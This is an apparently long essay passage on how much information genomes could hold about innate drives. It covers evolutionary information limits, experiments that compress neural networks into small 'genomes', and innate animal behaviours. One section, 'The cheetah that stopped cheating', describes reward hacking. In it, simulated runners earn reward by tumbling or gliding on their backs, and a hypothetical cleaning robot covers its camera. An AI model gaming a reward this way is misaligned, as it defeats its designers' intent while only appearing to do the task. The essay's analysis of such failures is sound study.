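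The geneticist Motoo Kimura had reached a similar result in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He showed that information accumulates in proportion to the loss of fitness involved in replacing one gene variant with a better one. Using his estimate of that loss, he calculated a rate of about 0.29 bits per generation and put the total at around 10⁸ bits since the Cambrian period began 500 million years ago. Robert Worden argued in 1995 that the information expressed in any one part of an organism's make-up typically grows by a small fraction of a bit per generation, and he revisits this result in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022).

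These limits would leave little room for new human drives. If our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about 6 million years ago and a generation lasts 25 years, there have been 240,000 generations since. Kimura's rate gives about 70,000 bits, or 9 kilobytes, for every adaptive change in the hands, gut, immune system and brain over that period.

Hledík and colleagues showed that the earlier limits were too strict. They measure information by comparing evolution under selection with evolution by chance alone. If selection reliably determines the letters at n positions that would otherwise be random, it has added 2n bits, and if it only makes a letter somewhat likelier, it has added a fraction of a bit. They prove that the information D in a population can grow in one generation by at most

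ΔD ≤ k N C

where N is the population size, C measures in bits how unequally individuals reproduce, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. The earlier limits amounted to C alone, so the new one can be higher by a factor of N or more.

The difference comes from weak selection. Suppose one individual in a thousand carries a useful variant, which by chance alone would take over the population with probability 1/1,000. Selection could make the takeover certain in one generation by letting only the carrier reproduce. That adds about 10 bits of information and takes 10 bits of selection, the same one-to-one ratio used in the earlier calculations. Weak selection spreads a slight advantage over many generations and can add up to N bits of information for each bit of selection. Hledík and colleagues also simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 positions under weak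 selection. Each position held about 0.09 bits of information, but together they held 88, and maintaining them took 0.0012 bits of selection per generation.

Older limits on how much information selection can maintain have a similar weakness. Under one, selection could protect only about 1/μ positions, where μ is the mutation rate per position. At a human rate of roughly 10⁻⁸, that is 100 million positions, or 25 megabytes, the bound Yudkowsky proposed for the human genome. According to *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, a computer simulation contradicted his calculation, although that doesn't show the true amount is larger. Watkins (2008), in *Selective breeding analysed as a communication channel*, found that sexual species can maintain the most information when their genomes are very long and selection only weakly determines each element.

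For a population of 10,000 and a modest C of 0.03, the newer limit is 600 bits per generation. Over 240,000 generations, this comes to 144 million bits, or 18 megabytes, about 2,000 times Kimura's figure. Hledík and colleagues think evolution is unlikely to have come near this rate, because some selection was strong and therefore inefficient, and some later reversed. The true figure could be almost anywhere below the limit, so population genetics doesn't show that recent human drives must be simple.

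Even 9 kilobytes might be enough, because the ancestral genome already built a working set of drives. Choosing one of about a thousand strengths for an existing drive takes 10 bits, so 70,000 bits would cover 7,000 such adjustments. Some recent genetic changes did affect the brain. Human accelerated regions are stretches of DNA that have changed ten times faster than expected since the split from chimpanzees. Yin Shen's group studied these regions in neurons grown from human and chimpanzee cells. UCSF's *Human Chromosomes Evolved at Hyperspeed to Give Us Better Brains* (2025) reports that they gave humans an advantage in brain development, but a difference in how neurons develop does not identify a specific drive.

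### The rest of the decoder

All these genome figures assume a particular decoder, a living egg in a suitable environment. *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) describes how much the egg supplies. It comes with proteins that read the DNA and with chemical packaging that leaves some stretches readable and others closed. As cells divide and specialise, they make new proteins and change the packaging, so the embryo builds further decoders. Protein folding, adhesion between cells and tension in membranes follow from physics and chemistry, so the genome doesn't have to encode them.

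Nobody has measured how many bits the egg adds to the genome. The mother's genome directed the production of the egg's proteins and packaging, so the information in them isn't wholly independent of the genome. But a genome is useless without a working cell, much as the source code of a compiler written in its own language is useless without a working copy of the compiler. Some biologists go further and treat the cell, the environment and, in some species, culture as inherited resources on the same footing as genes. This matters a great deal for human values, because a child normally grows up among people who already have them.

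Mitchell and Cheney propose that the genome works more like a generative model, a program that has learned the regularities of, say, horse pictures and can produce new horses that differ in detail. They reject the common comparison to a blueprint, in which each part of the plan corresponds to a part of the building. Most traits depend on many genetic variants, and most variants affect several traits. If drives are like other traits in this respect, no single stretch of DNA contains the value specification, so nobody can measure its size by counting the letters in one stretch. Yet breeders can change one trait while leaving the average of others alone, so evolution may be able to adjust a drive that has no section of its own. Mitchell and Cheney offer the generative model as an analogy and leave open how much self-organising physics contributes to development.

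The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger stresses that growth takes time and energy and has no shortcuts. At each step, he writes in a book passage quoted in TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (2021), active genes make products that change which genes become active next. The only way to find out what the genome's program builds is to run it. Running it takes computation but, as with AlphaZero's training, adds nothing to the description length. Because the program has to be run, someone with the complete human genome couldn't read the drives off it, and a designer couldn't easily work backwards from a desired set of values to a genome that would produce them.

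Growth also involves chance. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (Lachi, Huang and colleagues) treats a genome as specifying a collection of possible brains, with each individual a random draw from it. The fly data partly support this. When researchers compared Dorkenwald's map with an earlier map of part of another fly's brain, the numbers of cells of each type and the strong connections largely agreed. But the main neurons of the mushroom body, which flies need for learning about smells, varied a great deal, and some of their wiring is close to random.

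A brain wired at random would take as many bits to describe as one full of knowledge, so some unknown part of the 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits records accidents of growth that have nothing to do with values. The genome doesn't have to specify these accidents, only what working brains have in common. In rate-distortion terms, natural selection allows large errors in the wiring as long as behaviour stays good enough.

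### From a small genome to simple values

The size of the genome sets only a loose upper limit on how long a description of innate human drives must be. Given a human egg and its normal surroundings, 6.2 billion bits are enough to specify every innate drive, along with the rest of the body. If the functional part is closer to half a billion bits, it is equivalent to 21,000 pages of text at 3,000 characters a page. The drives might fill a hundredth of those pages, which would be long for a specification, or they might fit on one page. This limit is too loose to support the argument people sometimes make that human values must have a short description because they came through a genome, which is small next to a brain.

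Shuvaev and colleagues note that simple wiring rules can produce the repeated modules of the visual system, but can't directly encode specialised knowledge such as a rat's innate fear of fox odour. Each such item presumably requires additional bits. Zador's example of a short but powerful rule is to find the network that plays Go as well as possible. This rule leaves the wiring to a learning process, as AlphaZero's reward does, and a genome that relies on drives does something similar.

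The genome doesn't limit how much information learned values can contain, because experience adds information too. Identical twins who grow up in different countries start with almost exactly the same DNA but can come to care about different people, places and religions. The brain's storage does impose a limit, around 10¹⁵ bits if the synapse counts are right, and most of that is available for things other than values.

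## Experiments that compress a neural network into a small genome

Zador's suggestion that a small genome favours wiring rules that carry over to new situations is hard to test on animals, because nobody can shrink a rat's genome a thousandfold and see how the rat behaves. Researchers can do something close to that experiment with artificial neural networks, in which numbers called weights set how strongly simple units called neurons influence one another. Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, looked for small descriptions from which a computer could build a network that works before any training of its own. They call this ability innate performance.

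These descriptions encode skills, such as reading digits or running, not drives. The experiments therefore can't measure how many bits a drive needs, but they test whether a compact description of behaviour holds up better in new conditions than a long one.

### A small network that generates a large one

The method uses two networks. The larger one, the phenotype network or p-network, performs the task. The smaller one, the genomic network or g-network, takes the place of the genome. It takes any two neurons in the p-network as input and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it once for every pair produces all the p-network's weights.

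The g-network tells neurons apart by their labels, which are strings of binary digits. In the simplest experiment, the p-network reads handwritten digits from images of 28 by 28 pixels. Each input neuron's label has ten binary digits, five for each coordinate of its pixel, in a code that gives neighbouring positions similar labels. Each of the 800 neurons in the middle layer just has a number as its label. A g-network takes two labels, 20 binary digits in all, and outputs one weight. The labels loosely imitate the molecular tags on real neurons, which help growing nerve fibres find their partners.

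Training alternates between the two networks. The researchers first give the p-network random weights and train it briefly on 10,000 images. They then train the g-network to reproduce the resulting weights from the labels. The g-network has far fewer parameters (adjustable numbers) than there are weights to reproduce, so it can only approximate them. The approximate weights become the p-network's starting point for the next round. After 500 rounds, the p-network's weights have moved towards values that work well and that a small g-network can generate.

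The aim is to minimise

J = E₀(G) + λH(G)

where E₀(G) is the error of the p-network built from genome G before any further training, H(G) is the amount of information in the genome, and λ sets how much extra error is worth accepting to save a bit. In practice Shuvaev and colleagues chose a size for the g-network, minimised the error at that size, and then tried another size. They used the number of parameters as a substitute for H(G).

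The smallest possible genome grows very slowly with the size of the network, much more slowly than a list of connections. Each of the N neurons needs log₂ N binary digits for a unique label, so the g-network needs 2 log₂ N inputs, and its minimum number of parameters grows in proportion to log N. Doubling the number of neurons adds one digit to each label.

For a brain of 10¹¹ neurons, each label would have 37 binary digits. One of the g-networks for the digit task has 951 parameters, and widening its input to take two such labels would bring it to about 2,600. At 32 bits per parameter, that is roughly 80,000 bits for a network that could assign a strength to every possible connection in a human brain. But 80,000 bits can distinguish at most 2⁸⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ wirings, a tiny fraction of those possible, and there may be no working brain among them. The logarithm of the number of neurons gives the bits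 needed to tell them apart, but specifying a useful pattern of connections may take far more.

### How small the genomes became

The table gives some of the results. The bit counts assume 32 bits per parameter, a common format for storing such numbers.

| Task | Parameters in genome | Genome in bits | Compression | Score before training | Score of fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
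| Handwritten digits | 1,973 | 63,000 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 613 | 20,000 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 14,958 | 480,000 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3,798 | 120,000 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

In CIFAR-10, a network classifies small colour photographs of things such as aeroplanes, cats and cars. Guessing would score 10 percent on either this or the digit task, since each has ten categories. Shuvaev and colleagues also shuffled the generated weights of a digit network, which kept their overall distribution but changed their positions. The network's initial score fell to 10 percent, so the genome had encoded where the weights belonged as well as their typical sizes.

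Networks trained to play two Atari video games could be compressed even further. The full network for BeamRider, in which the player shoots down enemy ships, had 3.3 million parameters. The compressed network's initial play stayed close to the fully trained level up to about 3,500-fold compression, which leaves roughly 900 parameters, or 30,000 bits. Results for Space Invaders were similar, with compression of up to 2,855-fold.

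The BeamRider experiment comes closer than the image tasks to measuring learned values, because its network estimates how much future score each action will bring. These estimates play the same role as AlphaZero's evaluations of board positions, and tens of thousands of bits were enough to encode them. However, they all serve the single goal of scoring points, which the genome did not encode.

A compression ratio also depends on how much of the original network was redundant. Shuvaev and colleagues mention that ordinary pruning can remove 90 percent of a network's parameters with little loss of accuracy, so a tenfold reduction is often possible without a genome. The parameters in the table also leave out some of the information built into the decoder. For instance, the CIFAR-10 network applies the same small filters all over an image, a design that suits images and that the researchers supplied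 by hand. The figures are description lengths conditional on that design and the labels. They might be too high, since each parameter may need fewer than 32 bits.

None of these ratios comes near the one the human genome implies, which technology cannot yet match, according to a Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory news release by Diamond.

### What transferred to new tasks

Shuvaev and colleagues took the network generated from a small genome to recognise digits and trained it to recognise clothing, in images of the same size and format. It learned somewhat more slowly than a network with random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. If a small genome forces a network to keep only general features, those features should have helped with the new task. The network's features did look general, since they resembled edge detectors, whereas those of the uncompressed network seemed tuned to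 particular digits.

The result was better with CIFAR-10, a set of photographs. Starting from a network trained on CIFAR-10 cut the training needed to read house numbers in street scenes from about 20 passes through the data to one. Starting from a network generated from the compressed genome worked just as well, so compression preserved what was useful for the new task, even though the genome had 92 times fewer parameters than the full network.

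The benefit came from the early layers, which process the image first. When the researchers transferred only the first layer and gave the others random weights, the generated version reached 50 percent accuracy after 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy of the trained weights. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch. Those layers sort images into aeroplanes, cats and so on, so the genome had preserved what the old task required even where it was wrong for recognising house numbers.

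Compression gave the networks a higher starting score on their original task but no lasting advantage in learning speed. On CIFAR-10, a generated network improved from its higher starting score along the same curve as a network that had reached that score by ordinary training.

### The cheetah that stopped cheating

The result most relevant to values comes from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that is rewarded for moving forward and penalized for using force. After several thousand attempts, ordinary agents sometimes learned to run, but more often they found odd solutions such as tumbling on their heads or flipping over and gliding on their backs, which earned about as much reward. Shuvaev and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer didn't intend.

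Agents that started from a genome 4.9 times smaller than the full network did none of this. They moved conventionally from the first attempt onward. When the researchers increased gravity by 50 percent, the compressed agents did badly at first but improved after several hundred attempts. Uncompressed agents that had already trained under normal gravity took much longer to adapt. The researchers attribute this to the agents having to unlearn their tricks, which didn't work under stronger gravity.

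This is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. The learning curves come from four training runs, and Shuvaev and colleagues don't count how often each strategy appeared. The compression, from 6,092 parameters to about 1,240, was mild compared with the thousandfold reductions in the Atari games. The comparison also changed both the size of the description and the training procedure, since only the compressed agents went through repeated cycles of training and approximation. Some other way of smoothing the weights might also have removed the tricks.

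The researchers compressed the agent's policy, the rule that turns what it senses into what it does, not its goal. Both groups had the same reward, which was already very short and had no term for staying upright. Compression affected which of several high-scoring policies the agent settled on. Here it favoured the one people wanted, presumably because a regular gait is simpler to generate than a well-timed tumble. In other tasks, it could favour a policy people don't want. If a cleaning robot earns reward whenever its camera shows no dirt, covering the camera is a much simpler policy than cleaning the house, so pressure towards short policies would make the robot more likely to cover the camera.

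### Wiring by genes and cell types

A g-network is a convenient stand-in for development, and its inner workings don't correspond to anything in an embryo. Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, used an encoding closer to biology. Each neuron expresses some number G of genes at various levels, and a table records how strongly each pair of genes encourages or discourages a connection. If X contains the expression levels and O is the table, the weights are

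W = X O Xᵀ

Training adjusts X and O directly, and these determine the weights. Shuvaev and colleagues instead train the weights first and then approximate them.

Storing a separate expression level for every gene in every neuron saves little space. On a single-layer digit classifier with 7,840 weights, this version needed nine genes, and 90 percent as many parameters as the network, to match the 93 percent accuracy of ordinary training. A second version places the neurons on a grid and lets each gene's expression peak at one point and fade with distance, so three numbers describe a gene's pattern across a whole layer, regardless of the layer's size. With this version, a two-layer network exceeded 80 percent accuracy at about 4,000-fold compression, or around 155 parameters. Shuvaev and colleagues had reached 79 percent at 1,038-fold on a network of nearly the same size.

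The genome can be so short because the grid arranges the neurons in the same way as the pixels. The decoder therefore starts with information about which neurons receive input from neighbouring parts of the image. Each neuron's position also identifies it, so the genome's size no longer grows with N, even logarithmically.

Barabási and colleagues also tested a non-biological control, which builds the weights by multiplying a fixed random matrix by a small learned one. On the two-layer network, it was about as accurate as the spatial gene rules for a given number of parameters. Much of the compression is therefore possible because digit reading requires little information, which a quite different encoding can also exploit. On CIFAR-10, the gene rules reached 52.5 percent accuracy, only slightly better than the 50.6 percent of a small standard network with the same number of parameters.

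Lachi and colleagues sort neurons into cell types. For each pair of types, their genome specifies an average connection strength and a spread, and the computer uses these to draw each weight at random. On digits and CIFAR-10, this method did better than the g-network method at high compression and worse at low compression. It was weaker at controlling simulated bodies. Even with as many cell types as neurons, and so no compression, HalfCheetah agents reached only about 45 percent of the ordinary agents' reward. Performance fell steeply below about 16 types.

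One such genome can produce different individuals. When Lachi and colleagues drew 100 networks from a single genome to control a four-legged robot, skill on rough ground had almost no relation to skill on stairs (a correlation of 0.065). They see this variation as an advantage because a varied population is more likely to include some members that survive a change in the environment. In a value specification it would be a drawback, because a species can survive if a few individuals turn out badly, but someone who relies on a single agent needs that agent to turn out well.

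### Inheriting a head start in learning

Most of these genomes are optimized for good performance at birth. A genome can also specify a network that starts out unskilled but learns quickly, which is closer to the human case. Barabási and colleagues tested this on characters from many alphabets, where a network had to tell five unfamiliar characters apart after seeing one example of each. An outer loop adjusted the wiring rules, and an inner loop trained the resulting network for two steps on each new set of characters. At tenfold compression, networks built from these rules scored 90.5 percent, slightly above the 89.5 percent of an uncompressed network, and at 1,000-fold they still scored 83.2 percent. With longer training in the outer loop, the uncompressed network began to overfit and lost accuracy on new characters, but the compressed ones did not.

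Kotar and Tuckute (2025), in *Model Connectomes*, applied a similar idea to language models and counted the inheritance in bits. They trained a model with 124 million weights on 4 billion tokens, removed the fifth of the weights closest to zero, and reset the rest to a fixed positive or negative value. They repeated this over six generations until a quarter of the weights remained. The next model inherits only a wiring diagram that marks each possible connection as absent, positive or negative. With 75 percent absent and the rest evenly divided between the two signs, each entry carries

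0.75 log₂(1/0.75) + 2 × 0.125 log₂(1/0.125) ≈ 1.06 bits

or about 131 million bits (16 megabytes) in total, 15 times less than the full set of weights at 16 bits each. Any pattern in where the connections lie would reduce that further.

Kotar and Tuckute then trained the network with the inherited diagram on 100 million tokens, roughly the language a child hears by the age of ten. It predicted text better than a network with a random diagram of the same density and better than a full network without any inheritance. A larger version, with 109 million active weights, performed nearly as well as a 124-million-weight model trained on 40 times as much text. Unlike the networks of Shuvaev and colleagues, these models have little skill before training, but what they inherit makes them learn faster. The 131 million bits help a model learn language but do not specify what it will later say or prefer.

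In these experiments, what one generation learns passes directly into the next generation's inheritance. Biologists call this Lamarckian inheritance, and animals can't do it because a parent's experience doesn't rewrite its DNA. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that natural selection can reach a similar result more slowly. If individuals who learn a useful behaviour quickly have more offspring, genes that supply part of the behaviour in advance will spread, which is called the Baldwin effect. This argument is reasonable, but while the experiments show that small genomes for these tasks exist, they provide little evidence about how easily evolution could find them. The genomes in these experiments also encode only starting weights, whereas *NeuroAI for AI Safety* points out that a real genome encodes the mechanisms of learning as well.

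### Small genomes under changed conditions

Two studies from 2026 tested more directly whether networks with small genomes are robust. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi et al., 2026) used a g-network to wire together up to several dozen copies of one module. The task was to remember a stream of binary digits and report, for example, whether the last 40 contained an odd number of 1s. When the network is trained directly, the number of parameters grows with every module added, but with a g-network it stays nearly constant. The generated connections were also much more alike from module to module than the directly trained ones. When the researchers added random noise to the connections, the generated networks kept more of their accuracy, at least when the modules had fewer than 60 neurons.

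That advantage may be partly an artefact, because Hamidi and colleagues added noise of the same absolute size to both kinds of network. Their weights differ in scale, and the same noise does less damage to larger weights. Tolerating noisy wiring is also a narrower property than behaving acceptably in a new situation. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports that networks grown from a compact genome were 8.4 times as likely to be competent as randomly wired ones, but the comparison included only 65 competent random networks. The study also didn't test other compact encodings, so the advantage may not be specific to growth.

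Fehrman, Morra and Naumann (2026), in *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development*, changed the body and brain that the genome had to work for. They used an evolutionary algorithm, with no Lamarckian step, to find a small network that generates the wiring of a simulated animal from the positions of its neurons. One version of the animal, modelled loosely on a young fish, grew from 80 to 164 internal neurons. Its eyes, its brain and the speed of its neurons also changed. It had to turn with a moving pattern or swim towards a light.

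Wiring rules that evolved at a single age generally failed at other ages. Rules that evolved only in the mature animal scored highest in training but did badly in younger ones, sometimes making them spin continuously. Rules that evolved in the youngest animals also failed when Fehrman and colleagues let the brain grow without adding neurons, so new neurons weren't the only cause. When the researchers instead selected rules for their average performance at three ages, and gave them the animal's age as an input, behaviour often held up across the whole period of growth, including at ages not used in selection. The rules were compact in every case, and the improvement came from selecting across several ages and letting the wiring depend on age.

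## Innate behaviour in insects, birds and mammals

Researchers chose the skills encoded in the compressed networks, whereas the innate behaviours encoded in real genomes evolved by natural selection. Biologists can identify some of these behaviours by raising animals with no chance to learn them and seeing whether they appear anyway. For each behaviour, it helps to know what the animal inherits, how little is needed to trigger the behaviour, and how it fails.

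Innate behaviours fall roughly into three kinds. An animal may inherit a complete motor program, a sequence of movements it can perform without being taught, such as digging a burrow of a certain shape. It may inherit a response to a cue, which is a simple, detectable sign of something that mattered to survival, as the smell of mould is a sign of poison. Or it may inherit a learning bias, which makes it learn some things much more readily than others. Only a learning bias works much like a drive, but all three show what sort of thing a genome can specify.

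In the best-studied cases, the trigger is usually a smell, shape or movement, a measurement of the animal's own body, or a simple statistic such as how long two children have lived in the same home. Each is a proxy that works as long as it accompanies the thing that mattered to survival.

### Inherited routines

A male fruit fly courts by following a female, tapping her with a foreleg, singing with one vibrating wing, licking her genitals and trying to copulate. Much of this depends on a gene called *fruitless*. Cells splice (cut and rejoin) the gene's RNA copy differently in males and females, and only the male version leads to a working protein. In *fruitless splicing specifies male courtship behavior in Drosophila*, Demir and Dickson (2005) engineered flies to produce only one version, regardless of sex. Males needed the male version to court. Females with the male version courted other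 females but were otherwise normal.

A choice between two versions takes 1 bit, but that bit is a pointer to instructions the developing fly already holds for building both kinds of brain. Describing how the two brains differ takes far more bits. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) mapped the whole nervous system of a male fly and compared its brain with female ones in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*. They found 262 types of neuron that only males have, 69 that only females have and 114 that differ in form, alongside 7,205 that look the same in both. The courtship neurons also depend heavily on the rest of the brain. *Sexually-dimorphic neurons in the Drosophila whole-brain connectome* reports that the types marked by *fruitless* or a related gene, *doublesex*, typically receive more of their input from other neurons than from one another.

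Demir and Dickson's conclusion that the splicing of one gene specifies "essentially all aspects" of the behaviour now looks too strong. *The Sex-Determination Genes fruitless and doublesex Specify a Neural Substrate* notes that the altered females court less than males do and never attempt copulation. Baker, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *The role of fruitless in specifying courtship behaviors across divergent Drosophila species*, repeated the experiment in *Drosophila virilis*, which diverged from the common laboratory fly almost 60 million years ago. One copy of the altered gene had almost no effect on courtship. With two copies, females sang the male song in 8 of 24 pairings, and they sang just over a tenth as much of it as males do. When Baker and colleagues retested the original species, the altered females held out a wing but produced no proper song.

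Learning can also replace part of what the gene supplies. Males without the male protein don't court if they grow up alone, but after living in a group they begin to court the kind of fly they lived with, whatever its sex or species. The gene therefore seems to help determine whom a male courts as well as how. Very bright light makes even normal males court other males, according to *Intense light unleashes male–male courtship behaviour in wild-type Drosophila*.

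Some inherited routines include a calculation. A desert ant may wander as far as 1,200 metres from its nest and then walk straight back, as *Path integration in a three-dimensional world* describes. It gets its direction mainly from the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky. If it walks distances d₁, d₂ and so on in directions u₁, u₂ and so on, the way home is

h = −(d₁u₁ + d₂u₂ + … + dₙuₙ)

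The genome has to supply a way of keeping this running total. The numbers in it come from each trip.

The ant seems to measure distance by totalling its strides on the way out and taking the same number on the way home. Researchers trained ants to walk 10 metres along a channel to a feeder. They then lengthened some ants' legs by gluing on pig bristles, cut other ants' legs short, and released them to walk home along a parallel channel. Each group contained 25 ants. Normal ants began searching for the nest after 10.2 metres, ants on stilts after 15.3 metres and ants on stumps after 5.75 metres. When the altered ants later walked out to the feeder on their new legs, both groups judged the return distance correctly, at 10.55 metres on stilts and 10.25 metres on stumps.

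Stride counting explains the direction of the error better than its size. Stilts lengthened the stride by only 14 percent, but the ants overshot by about half. The researchers closed most of the gap by assuming that the ants ran at 0.48 metres per second, although ants on stilts averaged 0.29. *The desert ant odometer* (2007) followed with a model that includes both stride length and walking speed. Ants also judge distance from the movement of the ground across their field of view, and *Two distance memories in desert ants* suggests that the two methods evolved independently. Counting strides works as long as an ant's legs stay the same length between the outward journey and the return, as they always did before researchers glued on bristles as stilts.

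Digger wasps became the standard example of how rigid such routines can be. A female *Sphex* paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she inspects the inside, then pulls it in. In the popular story, which *A New, Better BET* quotes, someone moves the cricket a few inches away during the inspection. The wasp brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again, and on one occasion this happened 40 times. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous.

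In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the observation to the French naturalist Henri Fabre in 1879, followed the experiments up to 1985, and found that the results don't support the story's simple message. Fabre himself described wasps elsewhere that dropped the inspection after two or three repeats and dragged the cricket straight in. Wasps can evidently change a step in an inherited routine, and they differ in how soon they do so.

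Burrowing mice offer the best chance to count the genes behind an innate behaviour. The North American deer mouse (*Peromyscus maniculatus*) digs a short, simple burrow. Its relative, the oldfield mouse (*Peromyscus polionotus*), digs a long entrance tunnel, a nest chamber and an escape tunnel that rises almost to the surface. Mice whose ancestors have lived in laboratories for generations still dig the burrow of their species, according to *Peromyscus mice as a model for studying natural variation*. In *Interspecific variation in cooperative burrowing behavior by Peromyscus mice*, researchers left mice in large sand-filled enclosures for two nights and then made foam casts of the burrows. The mice dug burrows typical of their species whether they worked alone or in pairs.

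Jesse Weber and colleagues crossed the two species in 2013 and looked for stretches of DNA associated with burrow shape in the descendants. They found three regions that affected the length of the entrance tunnel and one that affected whether there was an escape tunnel. The two features can therefore vary separately. *Behavioral genetics and genomics* mentions the Aztec mouse, which digs a long burrow but no escape tunnel.

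If each of the four regions comes in two versions, 4 bits are enough to specify which combination a mouse has. Burrowing itself takes more than 4 bits, because all these species dig with the same rhythmic movements of the head and limbs, and the shared part of the genome has to produce those movements and the urge to make them. The cross measures something like the conditional description length of one species' burrowing given the other's. Each region also contains many genes, so the difference between the species' burrowing may involve more than four changes.

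Other behaviours are harder to divide into separate genetic components. House mice on Gough Island in the South Atlantic have become unusually large, and their boldness and willingness to explore have also changed. *Genetics of behavioural evolution in giant mice from Gough Island* attributes the behavioural changes to multiple genetic changes with modest effects, and many of these effects appeared only at certain ages or in certain tests.

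### Cues tied to a response

Geosmin gives mould and damp soil their earthy smell, and fruit flies avoid it. *A Conserved Dedicated Olfactory Circuit for Detecting Harmful Microbes in Drosophila* (Stensmyr, Dweck and colleagues, 2012) reports that flies in a T-shaped maze turned away from geosmin at a dilution of one in a million. Benzaldehyde, a well-known fly repellent, needed a dose 1,000 times higher.

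The researchers made more than 1,000 recordings, covering every type of smell-sensing hair on the fly, and only one class of neuron responded to geosmin. When they tried 103 pure substances on these neurons, only geosmin had any effect. They then tried the odours of 14 natural sources, including fruit, dung and rotting meat, with about 2,900 detectable components in all. The neurons responded to a mouldy tomato, a clump of moss and a soil bacterium, and geosmin was the active component in each.

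Stensmyr and colleagues also showed that this one class of neuron controls the behaviour. Silencing these neurons abolished the avoidance. When the neurons were engineered to become active in warmth, flies avoided the warm arm of the maze. When the neurons were given an extra receptor for ethyl butyrate, a fruity odour that normally attracts flies, the flies no longer approached it. These neurons therefore produce aversion in response to anything that excites them.

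Geosmin is harmless, but it is a useful warning to flies because only a narrow range of microbes makes it, and many of those are toxic to them. Flies avoid laying eggs on the soil bacterium *Streptomyces coelicolor*, where the eggs don't develop into adults. When Stensmyr and colleagues offered a mutant strain that makes no geosmin, flies readily laid eggs on it, although it was just as deadly. Avoiding geosmin therefore doesn't protect flies from toxic microbes that don't make it.

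Specifying a fly's innate response to a smell takes few bits if the embryo already builds all of the roughly 52 known classes of smell neuron and the circuits for turning away. Picking out one class takes 5.7 bits, and choosing between approach and avoidance takes one more. Specifying the receptor takes more bits. Insect smell receptors are chains of roughly 400 amino acids. With 20 kinds of amino acid, each position holds at most 4.32 bits and the whole chain at most about 1,730. Many other chains would presumably work too, so fewer bits are needed. The genome must also ensure that the right neurons make the receptor.

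The response can change when the cue stops being useful. Of eight other fly species the researchers tested, seven had neurons devoted to geosmin. The exception was *Drosophila elegans*, which breeds in fresh flowers, where mould is less of a threat. Yellow fever mosquitoes also detect geosmin through a single channel, but it attracts them, because their larvae eat some of the microbes that produce it. *Geosmin Attracts Aedes aegypti Mosquitoes to Oviposition Sites* reports that geosmin works as bait in the field. Different insects have therefore evolved opposite responses to the same molecule.

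A more recent study, *Differential Coding of Fruit, Leaf, and Microbial Odours*, has questioned how exclusive the fly's geosmin channel is. It found that geosmin activated a broader set of brain regions, but not the one that Stensmyr and colleagues had identified. The study suggests a possible explanation for the difference, which is that it used geosmin diluted 1 in 200, a concentration far above the level at which the sensory neurons reach their maximum response. The original claim may hold only for the faint traces a fly is likely to meet.

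Flies have at least one more dedicated channel of this kind. *Drosophila Avoids Parasitoids by Sensing Their Semiochemicals via a Dedicated Olfactory Circuit* (Ebrahim, Dweck and colleagues, 2015) describes neurons that detect the odours of *Leptopilina* wasps, which lay their eggs in fly larvae. Up to 80 percent of larvae in nature fall victim to parasitic wasps, so selection for such a detector must have been strong. A fly has no general concept of poison or enemy that would cover a new danger, so each danger handled this way needs its own detector, and the description grows with the number of dangers.

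Mammals use visual cues in much the same way. In a test that Melis Yilmaz and Markus Meister introduced in 2013, a screen above a mouse's cage shows a dark disc that expands quickly, like the outline of a diving hawk. Mice run for shelter or freeze. They can react within 250 milliseconds, which *The neural circuits of innate fear* takes as a sign that the brain does little processing first. The superior colliculus, a midbrain area that receives signals directly from the eyes, appears to direct the response. *An ethologically relevant paradigm to assess defensive response* notes that the same kind of test also works on zebrafish and locusts.

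The result has held up well in other laboratories. *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli* reports that 58 adult male mice that had never seen such a disc either fled and then froze, or froze at once. According to *Different coding characteristics between flight and freezing in dorsal periaqueductal gray*, an expanding disc mainly causes flight, whereas a disc that sweeps across the screen mainly causes freezing. That would make sense if the expanding disc resembles a diving hawk and the sweeping disc resembles a hawk that may not have noticed the mouse.

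Innate behaviour can appear after birth. *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice* reports that 11 of 12 mice failed to flee from the disc at 16 days old, a few days after their eyes opened. They also moved slowly in general, so their ability to run may have been less developed than their fear.

A mouse that mistakes a disc on a screen for a predator and runs loses only a few seconds of feeding, but one that ignores a real hawk may be killed. A crude cue can therefore serve well if its errors are mostly false alarms. In this case, natural selection weights errors by their seriousness.

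### When an imitation works better than the original

A cue causes a different problem when something other than its normal source displays it more strongly. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen studied herring gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food. He found that a thin red rod with white bands drew more pecks than a realistic model of the parent's head. Biologists call such an exaggerated imitation a supernormal stimulus. Natural selection can correct a response only to things that ancestors encountered. If no parent ever had a bill like the rod, preferring the rod never harmed a chick's chances of survival, so selection did not stop the response from growing stronger outside the natural range.

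The best-known case in the wild comes from Dongara, Western Australia, where in September 1981 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw two male jewel beetles (*Julodimorpha bakewelli*) land on a 375-millilitre beer bottle and try to mate with it. They soon found two more males doing the same, as Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle* recounts. The males fly a metre or two above the ground in search of females, which are large, flightless, glossy and golden brown. A male on a bottle wastes his time and may be killed by ants, according to National Geographic.

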